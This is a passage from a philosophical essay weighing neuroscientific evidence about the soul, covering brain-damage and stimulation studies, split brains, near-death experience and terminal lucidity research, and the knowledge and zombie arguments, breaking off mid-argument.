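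Farah and Murphy did not rely on reductive materialism. Murphy's *Do Humans Have Souls?* (2013) defends non-reductive physicalism, partly to keep neurobiology courses from driving young Christians out of the church. Murphy also argues that the biblical authors were not interested in what parts a person has.

Two months later, the neurobiologist Edward Neafsey replied in *The Hard Problem* (2009), accusing Farah and Murphy of a naive faith in scientific progress. Nobody understands how processes in the brain give rise to experience, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness, and Neafsey thought that opinions about it should not pass for knowledge. *Do Not Underestimate Science* (2009), another letter that July, attributed to him the view that science will never explain consciousness, although he had said only that we are no closer to understanding it today.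 Farah and Murphy had already conceded that such an understanding might be more than a century away. Neafsey's point gives no particular support to souls, since property dualists can accept it without believing in them.

### Judgement, will and perception

Murphy's best-known example is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century American railway worker. An explosion drove an iron rod through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. His intellect seemed intact, but he could no longer control and direct his actions. Murphy also cites a stroke patient whose only mental deficit was that he could not use words for colours. Single cases like these are suggestive, but they lack a comparison group of similar uninjured people.

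Michael Koenigs and colleagues made that kind of comparison in 2007. They compared six people with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is important for emotion, with 12 healthy people and 12 people with brain damage elsewhere. Everyone judged 50 imagined situations. In one, people are hiding from enemy soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the question is whether to smother the baby. The groups gave similar answers to problems that involved no moral choice or no direct personal harm. But in hard cases like that of the baby, the six patients were more likely to approve of harming one person to save several.

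Six patients is a small sample, and the researchers could not know how these people would have answered before their injuries. But the comparison with other brain-damaged patients makes it unlikely that injury in general explains the result. The patients also understood the questions and knew the usual moral rules, so the damage seems to have changed how they weighed what they knew.

The Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who stimulated the brains of conscious patients before removing tissue that caused epilepsy, came to believe that the mind is separate from the brain. He could make a patient's hand move, but the patient would say that Penfield had done it. He also reported finding no place on the cortex where a current made someone believe or decide anything.

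In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move the hand, arm or foot on the opposite side. Stimulating the corresponding area on the left made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had made the movements, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating an area further forward made patients move, but they firmly denied having moved. Penfield's observation may still stand, because an urge is not a decision. But since a current can produce a desire, a dualist can no longer say that the brain only carries out what the soul wants.

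Imaging is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, since it shows only that brain activity and experience occur together. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a study of conscious perception for which supporters of two rival theories had agreed in advance what each predicted. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people by measuring blood flow or magnetic fields, or through electrodes that surgeons had implanted to treat epilepsy. The participants looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

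The researchers could tell from the brain activity what kind of image a person was seeing, and in some visual areas the activity lasted about as long as the image did. But one theory predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised throughout, and they did not. The other predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image vanished, and this was mostly missing. Neuroscientists therefore still disagree about which brain activity goes with conscious experience, even in the simple case of looking at a picture.

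*Neuroscience and the Non-Elimination of Theology* (2026) gives further reasons for caution. According to one statistical analysis it cites, more than half of the positive findings reported in psychology may be false, and the proportion is probably higher in cognitive neuroscience. Most volunteers also come from rich Western countries. These problems matter for detailed claims about which brain region does what, but they do not affect the facts on which the argument against the soul mainly relies: general anaesthetics remove consciousness, alcohol impairs judgement and Alzheimer's disease destroys memory.

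### A soul that needs a brain

Churchland's textbook, the source of the circular argument from evolution, contains a better argument from such facts:

1. Suppose that reasoning, emotion and consciousness take place in a separate entity, which depends on the brain only for sensory input and for carrying out its decisions.
2. Then we would expect damaging or manipulating the brain to have relatively little direct effect on them.
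3. In fact it affects all of them greatly.
4. So there is probably no such entity.

Churchland wrote that this "comes close to being an outright refutation" of substance dualism. He added that it does not count against property dualism, because property dualists also locate mental activity in the brain. Feser (2009) points out that Churchland did not claim that this or any of his other arguments was conclusive on its own.

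*Neuroscience and the Non-Elimination of Theology* also makes the usual objection that Churchland argues within a materialist framework, which is metaphysical and not a scientific finding. That may be true of some of his other claims, but this argument has no premise about what minds are made of. Someone undecided about materialism can accept the second step as a reasonable expectation and the third as a report of what doctors see.

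The weak point is the word "only" in the first step. Lycan asks what dualist ever held that the mind depends on the brain for nothing more than input and output, and says that Descartes knew how detailed the dependence was. This is a little unfair to Churchland. Descartes thought that imagination and sensation need the brain, but he told his critic Pierre Gassendi that the mind makes no use of it in pure understanding. Lycan (2012), in *Is property dualism better off than substance dualism?*, acknowledges that Descartes also made an exception for free will, but replies that a dualist need not make the same exceptions. Churchland's argument therefore works against something close to Descartes's view, but not against every view on which people have souls.

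Lycan gives the dualist two explanations of why a soul might need a brain. The first is that the brain is a transducer, a device that converts one kind of signal into another, as a microphone turns sound into electric current. The signals that reach the eye contain much less detail than the resulting visual experience, so they need a lot of processing before a soul can see, and the brain may do it. The second is that the brain is a calculator. Most people need a physical aid for complicated reasoning, and a soul might likewise need one to reason. Lycan finds this picture implausible, but only because he already finds dualism implausible.

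These explanations work better for some findings than for others. A faulty transducer would explain why a stroke patient no longer sees half the world. Someone who loses a calculator can't do long division, but still cares about the same people and is still conscious. But brain damage had changed what Koenigs's patients thought it right to do, and a patient under anaesthetic is not thinking at all, so far as anyone can tell. To account for such cases, the dualist has to say that a soul needs the brain to care about things, and even to be conscious.

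The view that an immaterial intellect needs the body in order to think is coherent and old. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that the human intellect has no bodily organ of its own but cannot think without images that the body supplies. He cited the fact that people with injured brains lose the ability to understand things they used to know. Moreland (2023), in *On the alleged explanatory impotence/conceptual vacuity of substance dualism*, makes a similar point. If Smith needs a magnet to pick up iron filings that are out of reach, we would learn little about what Smith is by studying the magnet. Likewise, knowing what a person needs in order to think does not show what does the thinking.

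The example also shows a limit of this defence, because we can see Smith without the magnet, but nobody has uncontroversially observed a soul without a brain. Moreland answers that brain research is beside the point because people are directly aware of their souls. If he is right, the case for souls rests on introspection, and brain research can neither support nor undermine that part of it.

William James made a related proposal, that the brain might transmit consciousness instead of producing it. Some of its defenders cite reports of people with dementia who speak clearly shortly before they die. In *Does Consciousness Depend on the Brain?*, Keith Augustine criticises a recent defender, Chris Carter, for merely asserting that this hypothesis fits the facts as well as materialism does. Augustine thinks materialism explains them better. How much better it explains them depends on which kind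 of soul we compare it with.

Suppose that someone undecided about materialism starts with three hypotheses: that there is no soul, that there is a soul which reasons without the brain's help, and that there is a soul which needs the brain for all its mental activity. The evidence is that memory, judgement, emotion and consciousness depend on the brain.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the evidence | Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Probability after the evidence |
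|---|---|---|---|
| No soul | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| A soul that reasons unaided | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| A soul that needs the brain | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.41 |

To get the last column, we multiply the first two figures in each row, which gives 0.38, 0.003 and 0.27, and then divide each product by their sum, 0.653. The evidence makes the unaided soul very improbable but hardly changes the relative probability of the other two hypotheses, because the likelihood ratio between them is only 0.95 divided by 0.9, or about 1.06. The probability that there is a soul of some kind falls from 0.6 to about 0.42, almost entirely because the unaided soul has become so improbable.

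A critic of souls can object that 0.9 is too high, because the hypothesis that a soul needs the brain for something doesn't predict that it needs the brain for everything. Suppose there are five abilities, such as memory and moral judgement, and before seeing the evidence we thought the soul was as likely as not to need the brain for each, independently of the others. The chance that it would need the brain for all five is then 1 in 32, or about 0.03. Replacing 0.9 with that figure raises the probability that there is no soul to about 97%.

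The believer can reply that the abilities are not independent. Whatever makes a soul need a brain to remember may well make it need one to judge. Those who hold Aquinas's view can add that, long before modern neuroscience, they expected the soul to depend thoroughly on the brain. But anyone who adopts that view because the evidence counted against an unaided soul should give it a low starting probability, since it was only one of many possibilities beforehand. If the unaided soul had started at 50% and the soul that needs the brain at 10%, the second would have ended at about 19% and the hypothesis of no soul at 80%.

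A soul that needs the brain also does less to support the afterlife many believers hope for. If a soul can't remember, care or be conscious without a working brain, it won't do any of these after death unless it gets a new body or some other help, perhaps from God. Lycan argues in the 2012 paper that substance dualism does not by itself imply even that a soul could exist without a body. Many Christians expect a resurrection of the body, but those who also expect to be conscious before it need a soul that can be conscious without a brain until then.

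### Whether better brain data could decide

Chen and Yoshimi (2023), in *The metaphysical neutrality of cognitive science*, argue that most of what brain researchers could discover is compatible with every major position on mind and body. Dualists and idealists also accept that people who lose their visual cortex go blind. In the correlations researchers collect, brain activity can change for a while with no noticeable change in experience, as when a stimulus slowly grows stronger and the person doesn't notice until it passes a threshold. But Chen and Yoshimi know of no law by which experience changes while the brain stays the same.

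They describe this pattern as determination of the mind by the brain, and distinguish two forms. On strict determination, a form of supervenience, any two people whose brains were in exactly the same state would be in exactly the same mental state. On probabilistic determination, two such people would probably be in similar mental states. Their experiences would be like two draws from the same narrow bell curve, centred, for example, on feeling hungry.

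Physicalism fits the strict form best, since it rules out any mental difference between two people with identical brains. Chen and Yoshimi think most forms of idealism fit it too, because idealists can treat brains and minds as two aspects of one mental reality. Property dualists can also accept it if the laws tying experience to the brain are strict.

Substance dualism fits the probabilistic form better, because a channel between two different kinds of thing could be noisy. A soul might also make a decision a fraction of a second before the brain registered it. During that interval the mind would have changed but the brain would not, so one brain state would go with two mental states. A dualist can avoid this by making the match between mind and brain perfect, as Leibniz did, but Chen and Yoshimi think most forms of dualism cannot guarantee it.

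The two forms make different predictions, which suggests a test. Chen and Yoshimi imagine a person in a quiet room who usually reports silence but occasionally reports a tone, although nothing relevant has changed in the auditory cortex. People lie, get bored and make mistakes, and researchers can estimate how often. If the errors are independent, the variation in the reports should obey

observed variance = variance from measurement error + variance from loose determination

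If the brain completely fixes the mind, as strict determination holds, the last term is zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that reports vary by 10 units and known errors account for 9. The remaining unit would be some evidence against strict determination, and so for dualism. If the remainder shrank towards zero as instruments improved, the evidence would favour strict determination.

Chen and Yoshimi admit that the experiment might not be practical, and it has two further problems. First, no scanner records the state of every neuron, so two brain states that look the same may differ in ways that affect the report. Initially, a remainder would therefore show only that the measurements were incomplete. Second, a report is a movement of the mouth or hand. If the physical state of the brain fixes that movement, two identical brains will produce the same report even if the experiences differ.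 The test can therefore detect loose determination only if something non-physical affects what people say. It would be another way to look for the interference that physiologists have not found, and it could not detect experiences that have no effects.

Their thesis that brain research is mostly neutral is right about the positions they compare, but it does not extend to the view that a soul reasons without the brain's help. Such a soul could think very different thoughts while the brain stayed the same, and the evidence counts heavily against that.

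Wang Shuaixiang thinks the data favour physicalism more clearly. In *Causal Closure of the Physical, Russellian Panpsychism and Psycho-Neural Isomorphism* (2026), he argues from isomorphism, a one-to-one match between the structure of an experience and the structure of the brain activity that goes with it. If experience is nothing over and above brain activity, he reasons, the two should have the same structure. Researchers have found many such matches, and he thinks physicalism explains them better than other theories do.

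Wang's main example comes from binocular rivalry. When each eye sees a different picture, people see one picture for a few seconds, then the other, rather than a blend. In a 2004 experiment he describes, researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields during rivalry. Many areas showed rhythmic activity at the same frequency all the time, but this activity became precisely synchronised only when the person consciously saw the picture. The synchronised periods lasted a few seconds, about as long as each picture stayed in view. Wang takes this synchrony to be the brain's counterpart to the unity of what we see.

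Wang argues against Russellian panpsychists, who think that the simple experiences of matter's basic constituents together make up ours, rather than against believers in souls. He objects that our experience shows none of the fine structure that billions of particles would have. This objection has less force against the idea of a soul that needs the brain. If the brain supplies a soul with detailed information, the soul's experience should have the structure of that information, just as a television picture has the structure of the signal. The matches between the structure of experience and that of brain activity are then about as probable with such a soul as without one.

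Physicalism also may not predict matches as confidently as Wang supposes. If functionalists are right, a brain state's causal role is what matters, and a state can play that role without resembling what it represents. A computer can store a picture of a circle as a row of electrical charges that isn't circular. Wang admits that in some states, such as mystical experiences under psychedelic drugs, the structures seem not to match, and leaves physicalists to explain why. The matches that do exist count against an unaided soul, as the effects of damage and anaesthetics already did.

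### Split brains

Another argument concerns people who seem to have two minds. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The patients behave almost normally in daily life, but from the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others found in the laboratory that the halves no longer share much of what they see. Each half receives information from the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people only the left half can speak. If an experimenter briefly shows the word "key" on the left of a screen and "ring" on the right, the patient says "ring". But the patient's left hand, which the right half controls, will pick out a key from a set of hidden objects. It looks as if one mind saw "key" and another saw "ring".

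Jeff McMahan, in the 2002 book *The Ethics of Killing*, uses these cases against the soul. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. After the operation, a patient can have two streams of consciousness at once, neither of which includes the other's experiences.
2. If people have souls, each person's experiences belong to one soul.
3. A soul has no parts, so all the experiences it has at one time must occur together in a single consciousness.
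4. So the patient's experiences do not all belong to one soul, and people do not have souls of this kind.

None of these premises is about what minds are made of. The third, which many dualists have accepted, is about what it means for a thing without parts to have experiences.

Defenders of the soul reject the third premise. They answer that a soul may depend heavily on the brain, and that a thing without parts need not have access to all its thoughts at once. A single soul could see "key" and see "ring" without ever thinking "key ring", because the brain events that would combine them no longer occur. On this view, the surgery leaves the soul undivided but makes some of its thoughts unavailable to its other thoughts, as fatigue and forgetting do more mildly.

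This answers the claim that a soul with divided consciousness is impossible. It is harder to say what such a soul's life would be like. Forgetting separates thoughts that occur at different times, whereas a patient would have two experiences at once without being aware of having both. Many people find that as puzzling in a soul as in anything else, but this does not make it contradictory.

But the reply weakens an argument some dualists make from the unity of seeing and hearing at a single moment. If a soul's consciousness divides when a surgeon cuts some fibres, those fibres were at least partly responsible for its unity, so the unity of ordinary consciousness is weaker evidence for a soul.

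Other dualists have denied that both halves of the brain are fully conscious. The neuroscientist and Nobel laureate John Eccles thought that the self-conscious mind interacts only with the half that speaks. This view is consistent with a single soul, but the silent half can recognise a word and choose the matching object, which seems to require more than reflex.

Newer studies have made the first premise less secure. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues published tests of two patients whose corpus callosum had been surgically cut all the way through. The patients could report whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere in view, equally well in words or with either hand. But they could not say whether a shape on the left was the same as one on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person. Lukas Volz and colleagues, among them Gazzaniga,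 replied that the two halves of the brain might be cueing each other, for instance through small body movements that both can sense. In that case there could still be two streams of consciousness that cooperate well enough to look like one.

Tyler Santander and colleagues reported in 2025 that activity in the two halves of the brain was much less coordinated in patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut than in healthy people. Where surgeons had left about a centimetre of fibres at the back, coordination was close to normal. The researchers measured activity, not consciousness, so the result doesn't decide between Pinto and Volz. It suggests that the integration of the two halves depends on particular fibres, as both people who deny souls and believers in a soul that needs the brain would expect. Split brains, like anaesthetics and strokes, therefore count mainly against a soul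 that keeps its thoughts together without the brain's help.

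## Near-death experiences and terminal lucidity

The effects of brain damage count heavily against a soul that thinks without the brain's help. Some people nevertheless believe there is direct evidence of such a soul, and point to patients who report watching their own resuscitation from the ceiling, people with severe dementia who talk sensibly again shortly before they die, and children who seem to remember earlier lives. If people who deny souls dismissed these reports only because they already believed that minds are brains, the charge of circularity would be justified here.

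Derek Parfit did not believe in souls, but he thought that evidence could have supported them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a Japanese woman who claims to remember living as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age. She says that she buried a bracelet shaped like two fighting dragons beside a particular megalith, just before she died in battle. Archaeologists find the bracelet there, in earth undisturbed for at least 2,000 years, and many of her other predictions also prove true. Parfit thought that enough cases like this could give us reason to believe that something other than a brain carries memories from one life to the next, and that it might be a soul. He rejected souls partly because he knew of no good evidence of this kind.

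The philosopher Steven Hales replied that indefinitely many other hypotheses would be better than reincarnation, for example that technologically advanced aliens plant memories in people for their own amusement. Hales considers them better because they are testable in principle and fit our best current theories of physics and the mind. But the dispute is about whether those theories of the mind leave out something immaterial. Fitting them gives someone undecided about materialism no reason to prefer aliens to a soul, so this reply comes close to taking materialism for granted, as the critic complains.

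In *Memory as evidence of personal identity*, Dranseika asked 300 British and American adults to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly Parfit's story would support belief in reincarnation. The average was 4.0, with 5.4 among people who already believed in reincarnation and 2.9 among those who thought death is the end. Prior belief affected how people judged the evidence, which is a good reason to decide what would count as evidence before collecting it. Still, a third of those who thought death is the end offered reincarnation as an explanation without prompting.

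### Memories of cardiac arrest

Near-death experiences are vivid experiences that people report having had when close to death. They often include a feeling of peace, a bright light or a view of one's own body from above. Between 6% and 23% of cardiac arrest survivors report one, according to *The perceptual geometry and chromaticity of near-death experience spaces*. Having such an experience is not evidence for a soul, since a disturbed brain might produce it. *From laboratory targets to experiential authenticity* describes a proposal that people seem to leave their bodies when the brain fails to combine signals from vision, balance and limb position. That would explain seeing one's body from above, but not how a patient could see something visible only from there.

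Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues (2014), in *AWARE—AWAreness during REsuscitation*, tried to test whether patients can see their surroundings from above during cardiac arrest. They had about 1,000 shelves installed in hospitals, each with a picture visible only from above. Staff recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests, and the researchers interviewed 140 survivors, 101 of them in full. Nine had had near-death experiences, and two of these remembered seeing and hearing their resuscitation. Both of their arrests happened in rooms without a shelf, as did 78% of all the arrests.

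One of the two was too ill for a further interview. The other, a 57-year-old man, said he had watched from a corner of the ceiling, and his medical records supported his description of what happened. Based on how defibrillators work, the researchers estimated that he had been aware for up to three minutes while his heart was stopped. But from the bed he could have heard some of what he remembered, such as an automated voice giving instructions to shock the patient.

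The researchers had no recording of his brain activity. They thought his brain should not have been working at the time, but *Lapses of the Heart* explains that chest compressions can maintain a small fraction of normal blood flow, and that some parts of the brain may receive more blood than others. The brain may therefore still be active while the heart is stopped.

In a second study, *AWAreness during REsuscitation* (2023), Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues used a computer and headphones to present images and sounds to patients during resuscitation at 25 hospitals, and recorded their brain waves by electroencephalography (EEG). They had planned to study 900 to 1,500 patients but studied 567, of whom 53 survived and 28 completed interviews. Eleven reported memories, including six with near-death experiences. Nobody identified the image, and one person identified the sounds.

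The failure to identify the image is only weak evidence against perception outside the body, because only patients who seemed to look down from above would have had a chance to see it, and there must have been very few of them.

Some patients' brain waves were close to normal as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, and the researchers suggested that such activity might be a marker of near-death experiences. Greyson and van Lommel (2024), in *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity*, objected that no patient had both the activity and a near-death experience. Only two of the 28 people interviewed had EEG data, and neither had explicit memories. The objection is right, but Greyson and van Lommel go too far when they suggest that the activity is therefore not a marker of conscious experience. Nobody with explicit memories had EEG data, so the study cannot show whether anyone's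 brain was active during a near-death experience.

Planned operations are easier to study than emergencies. Surgeons repairing the aorta sometimes cool a patient to about 20 °C and stop the circulation. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) showed images and played the words "apple, pear, banana" to patients during such operations. The tablet used for this worked for 29 of the 36 patients, but only nine had usable EEG data. No patient remembered the images or words. When asked to name the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients named the right ones, which the researchers called a possible sign of learning. But these are among the first fruits anyone would name, so the result means little without knowing how often people who hadn't heard the words would name them. Three patients had other memories, but none of them had usable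 EEG data.

### Clarity shortly before death

Terminal lucidity is the unexpected return of clear thought and speech shortly before death in someone whose illness seemed to have ended both. Most recent discussion concerns people with severe dementia. Researchers often call any such episode in these patients "paradoxical lucidity", whether or not death follows soon.

Michael Nahm introduced the term "terminal lucidity" in 2009 and published a follow-up with Bruce Greyson the same year, *Terminal lucidity in patients with chronic schizophrenia and dementia*. Nahm and Greyson found 81 references to cases in people with mental disorders and were able to retrieve 49 reports, most of them from before 1849. According to Scientific American's *One Last Goodbye*, 43% of those 49 patients became lucid on the last day of life and 84% within the last week. These figures can't show that lucidity is linked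 to death, because the collection included only cases in which lucidity came shortly before death. The doctors who wrote the reports also had no brain scans and used diagnoses unlike today's.

The largest modern collection comes from an online survey that the psychologist Alexander Batthyány and Greyson reported in *Spontaneous Remission of Dementia Before Death* (2021). Nurses, doctors, relatives and other carers described episodes they had witnessed in the previous year, involving 124 people with dementia. About two thirds of these patients had been unresponsive or unconscious most of the time. According to the witnesses, 98 of the 124 spoke clearly and "just about" normally during the episode. Half of the episodes lasted less than about an hour, and most of the patients died within a day or so.

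The witnesses rated the patients' clarity by choosing from a short list of descriptions. Nobody tested the patients' memory or reasoning during the episode or recorded their brain activity. In 17 cases the researchers received medical records or statements from further witnesses. Relatives and professional carers gave similar answers, which is some evidence that grief did not distort the relatives' accounts. But the survey included only people who had seen an episode, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the episodes are. Also, 38% of respondents had found the survey through publications or lectures on "terminal" lucidity.

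Surveys with different samples differ on how often death soon follows a lucid episode. In Batthyány and Greyson's sample, about 93% of patients died within a week of the episode. Kim, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Early Descriptions of Family Caregivers' Experiences With Unexpected Lucidity*, surveyed 538 family carers of people with dementia. More than 60% had seen lucid episodes, but only 10% of the episodes came in the last week of life. Batthyány and Greyson had recruited partly through hospices and palliative care units, where many patients are already close to death.

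Two studies started with a set of deaths and looked for cases of terminal lucidity among them. In a New Zealand hospice, Sandy Macleod found six cases among 100 consecutive deaths, and researchers at a Korean hospital found six in the records of 338 deaths. Both studies included patients with many different illnesses, and Batthyány and Greyson point out that neither gives enough detail to tell whether the patients had appeared to lose their abilities permanently.

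Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia*, asked carers to log episodes of lucidity as they happened. Of 1,405 eligible patients, 151 took part, and the carers of 93 reported 267 episodes. These ranged from recalling old memories to making meaningful gestures, so many were much less striking than a final conversation. Possible triggers included music, anniversaries and changes in medication. If a change of antihistamine can restore some clarity, the brain probably still had some capacity that the illness had hidden.

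*Lucidity in the Deeply Forgetful* (2024), a literature review, searched five databases and found 30 relevant publications. They included case reports and surveys of carers, but also opinion pieces, law journal comments and speculation about mechanisms. Only about half were primary research. In *LUCIDITY IN DEMENTIA*, Gilmore-Bykovskyi and Eldadah (2022) describe the evidence as mostly anecdotes and retrospective reports, which is more accurate than the review's description of the episodes of lucidity as verified.

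### Murray, Pinker and Batthyány

In *Can Science Reckon With the Human Soul?* (Wall Street Journal, 17 October 2025), the American political scientist Charles Murray argued that these episodes are evidence that consciousness can exist independently of the brain. He thought near-death experiences and children's apparent memories of past lives were strongly suggestive but not proof, and that terminal lucidity was harder to explain away. He wrote that in the best cases, the patient had a medically verified disorder that made organised mental activity impossible, and several observers, including medical staff, recorded the lucidity. He compared finding an unknown ability of the brain that explains this to finding that blood can circulate after the heart has stopped. He ended by calling terminal lucidity evidence for the human soul.

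The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker replied in a letter later that month. His objections fall into several kinds, and only some of them have anything to do with materialism:

1. People overestimate the mental abilities of those they love. In the 1960s people confided in a primitive chatbot that understood nothing. Parents of autistic children believed that their children were typing messages when the adults were guiding their hands. Desperate relatives might likewise see a glimmer of response as lucidity and exaggerate it each time they retell the story.
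2. Murray cites no objective test, such as a standard neurological examination or questions about the patient's past with answers that can be checked.
3. Even if the reports are accurate, a gap in our knowledge of the brain isn't evidence that a soul fills it. If one circuit suppresses another and deteriorates first, the second may become active again.
4. The idea of a soul that returns is incoherent. Why would it leave, condemning a family to years of distress, and come back for only a few people? Does someone who declines gradually have half a soul?

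The first two objections don't assume materialism. If a company claimed that its pill restored clear thought in the last days of dementia, and its only evidence was the recollections of relatives and nurses, people would ask for tests and for a count of the patients who did not improve, whatever they believed about souls. The third objection doesn't assume materialism either. It gives a possible explanation, which is enough to answer Murray's claim that no other explanation is conceivable, though Pinker has no evidence that this happens in dying patients.

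The fourth objection counts against a soul that leaves the body and returns. It doesn't count against a soul that stays but needs a working brain to think, because such a soul would decline and recover with the brain. Pinker also ended his letter by appealing to the scientific consensus that the mind consists of brain activity. Using that consensus as a premise against Murray would beg the question, but Pinker used it mainly to compare the two views, and the first three objections don't depend on it.

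Murray replied that Pinker had ignored detailed clinical descriptions and the cases in Batthyány's book *Threshold*, and that advanced dementia destroys the networks that support memory and speech. He also conceded that his closing words had gone too far. He now said that terminal lucidity implied that consciousness can exist independently of the brain, but that calling it evidence for the soul was "a speculative leap on my part".

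Batthyány's letter followed on 5 November. Salvo's *Awake at the Last*, an article sympathetic to him, quotes his reply that physicians, nurses and hospice staff had corroborated many of the cases, and that his findings agreed with Macleod's study and the 2024 review. He added that "complexity cuts both ways", because advanced dementia destroys the intricate coordination of circuits.

Batthyány is right that the witnesses were not all grieving relatives, so Pinker's first objection covers only some of the reports. His answer to the second is weaker, because nurses' reports also rely on memory. The point about complexity is a good objection to the view that the brain's complexity alone explains lucidity. But it assumes that the patient's circuits were damaged beyond use, and in 45% of the survey's cases the diagnosis was just dementia of an unspecified kind. Doctors infer much of the damage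 from the patient's inability to speak or recognise anyone, so that inference becomes doubtful when the patient does both again.

### What a better study would record

In cardiac arrest studies, researchers need to choose the target pictures at random, hide them from staff as well as patients, and publish in advance what will count as a success. Suppose that a screen facing the ceiling shows one of ten pictures, and that three patients who report looking down from above each name the right one. By luck alone, all three would be right one time in 1,000. If patients really could see from there, and noticed and remembered the picture half the time, all three would be right one time in eight. The likelihood ratio in favour of real perception would be 125. But if there were a 1% chance that someone had told the patients about the pictures, the ratio would fall to about 12, so secrecy matters as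 much as the number of patients.

A study of lucidity needs a brain scan and a cognitive test before any episode. During the episode, researchers need to record video and brain activity and repeat the cognitive test. They should also ask the patient about events in their life that relatives can confirm but have not mentioned in the room. They would need to follow everyone in a group of patients, including those who never become lucid. At least one of six studies that the US National Institute on Aging has funded uses video near the end of life. This research is difficult because nobody knows when an episode will begin. It also raises an ethical problem, because a family that has waited years for a conversation may not want to spend it on a memory test.

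### What a confirmed case would count against

If a study did all this and a patient with severe, verified damage scored normally on the test, the result would contradict the belief that such damage permanently destroys the tested abilities. Materialists could give up that belief about dementia without giving up materialism. Nahm and Greyson themselves compared terminal lucidity with the temporary recoveries that fever caused in some people with syphilis of the brain. In *Terminal lucidity* (2012), they and their colleagues suggested that memory might work by different neurological processes near death, and hoped that studying them would lead to treatments.

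In an invented example, someone gives 89% to the view that advanced dementia destroys these abilities for good, 10% to the view that the brain can sometimes recover them, and 1% to the view that a soul can think without the brain. The 1% figure need not reflect prejudice, since the effects of brain damage and anaesthetics already make it improbable that a soul can think without the brain. If the test result is impossible on the first view and equally likely on the other two, the probability of the second view rises to about 91% and that of the third to about 9%. The result is evidence for the soul because it raises that view's probability about ninefold, but brain recovery is still ten times as probable.

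If brain recordings showed the patient's brain activity becoming more normal during the episode, the likelihood ratio would favour recovery over an unaided soul. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Terminal Lucidity*, some defenders of terminal lucidity suggest that the brain acts as a filter or transmitter for the mind, much as William James proposed. They would have to explain why years of damage to the filter made the patient less lucid, but the last few days of damage made the patient more lucid. Talking also requires moving the lips and tongue, which takes a good deal of working brain, so terminal lucidity could never show a mind operating without one.

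The strongest evidence from cardiac arrest that people can have experiences without a working brain would be a patient who correctly named a hidden picture shown only while recordings detected no brain activity. But electrodes on the forehead can miss activity deep in the brain, and someone might propose that the patient learned of the picture by telepathy or clairvoyance. If researchers repeated the result with better recordings, it would count against property dualists as well as materialists, because both usually hold that a person has experiences only while the brain is working. Buddhists who believe in rebirth without a self could accept the result and still deny that souls exist.

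## Introspection and thought experiments on the dualist side

Dualists think that studies of other people's brains leave out what each of us learns about the mind by introspecting. If introspection reveals features of the mind that no brain has, we cannot yet use simplicity to choose between dualism and materialism.

Critics often object that souls are superfluous because scientists don't need them to explain anything. Lycan replies on the dualist's behalf that this treats the mind as a hypothesis to explain behaviour, much as astronomers once posited Neptune to explain the path of Uranus. But we know our minds mainly through introspection, not by inferring a headache from our own groans, and we talk about them for many purposes besides explaining behaviour.

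This is a good answer about thoughts and feelings, but not about the soul. In the 2012 paper, Lycan grants that, if Hume is right, we are aware of our experiences but not of a self that has them, let alone an immaterial one. Believers who accept this need an argument to get from experiences to a soul.

### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson published the best-known form of the knowledge argument in 1982. In it, Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black, white and grey room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including which brain activity goes with which colour experience. Then she leaves the room and sees something red.

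1. Before leaving, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. So there was a fact about colour vision that she did not know.
4. So some facts about colour vision are not physical.

The argument relies on a contrast with the rest of science. Gertler points out in *Dualism* that someone who knew enough about water molecules could work out that an ice cube keeps its shape in a glass, even if they had never seen ice. Physical scientists explain things by how their parts are arranged and how those parts act on one another. What red looks like does not seem to follow from any such description.

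Daniel Dennett doubts the second premise because none of us can imagine knowing every physical fact. In his version of the story, someone tries to trick Mary with a blue banana, and she notices at once because she knows how her brain should respond to each colour. Deviatko (2025), in *Mind-Body Dualism and Asymmetry of Standards of Evidence*, objects that Dennett relies on the materialist intuition that physical knowledge is complete. Dennett's warning about our imagination doesn't depend on that intuition, but his story shows only how Mary could identify a colour once she saw it, not that she could have known beforehand what seeing it would be like.

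A more common reply accepts that Mary learns something but denies that she learns a new fact. Someone may know that nitrous oxide dulls pain without knowing that laughing gas does. When they find out, they learn a second way of thinking about the same gas. Mary likewise had a scientific concept of the experience of red, and seeing red gives her another concept of the same experience. Papineau argues that the scientific description seems to leave the feeling out because using the new concept calls up a faint copy of the experience, while thinking about neurons does not.

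The dualist can answer that a person who knew enough chemistry, and enough about how people use words, could work out that laughing gas is nitrous oxide. Mary knows everything of that kind, yet she can't work out what red looks like. Materialists who draw the comparison with laughing gas must therefore hold that the physical facts necessitate the facts about experience in a way nobody could deduce. Gertler calls this a brute necessity and says that explanations elsewhere in science do not need one. This counts against materialism but does not refute it, since the difficulty may come from the peculiar way we acquire concepts of our own experiences.

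### A duplicate without experience

David Chalmers developed the conceivability argument most fully in 1996. It concerns a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to you and behaves exactly as you do but feels nothing.

1. We can conceive of a zombie without finding any contradiction in the idea.
2. If we can conceive of something in this way, it is possible.
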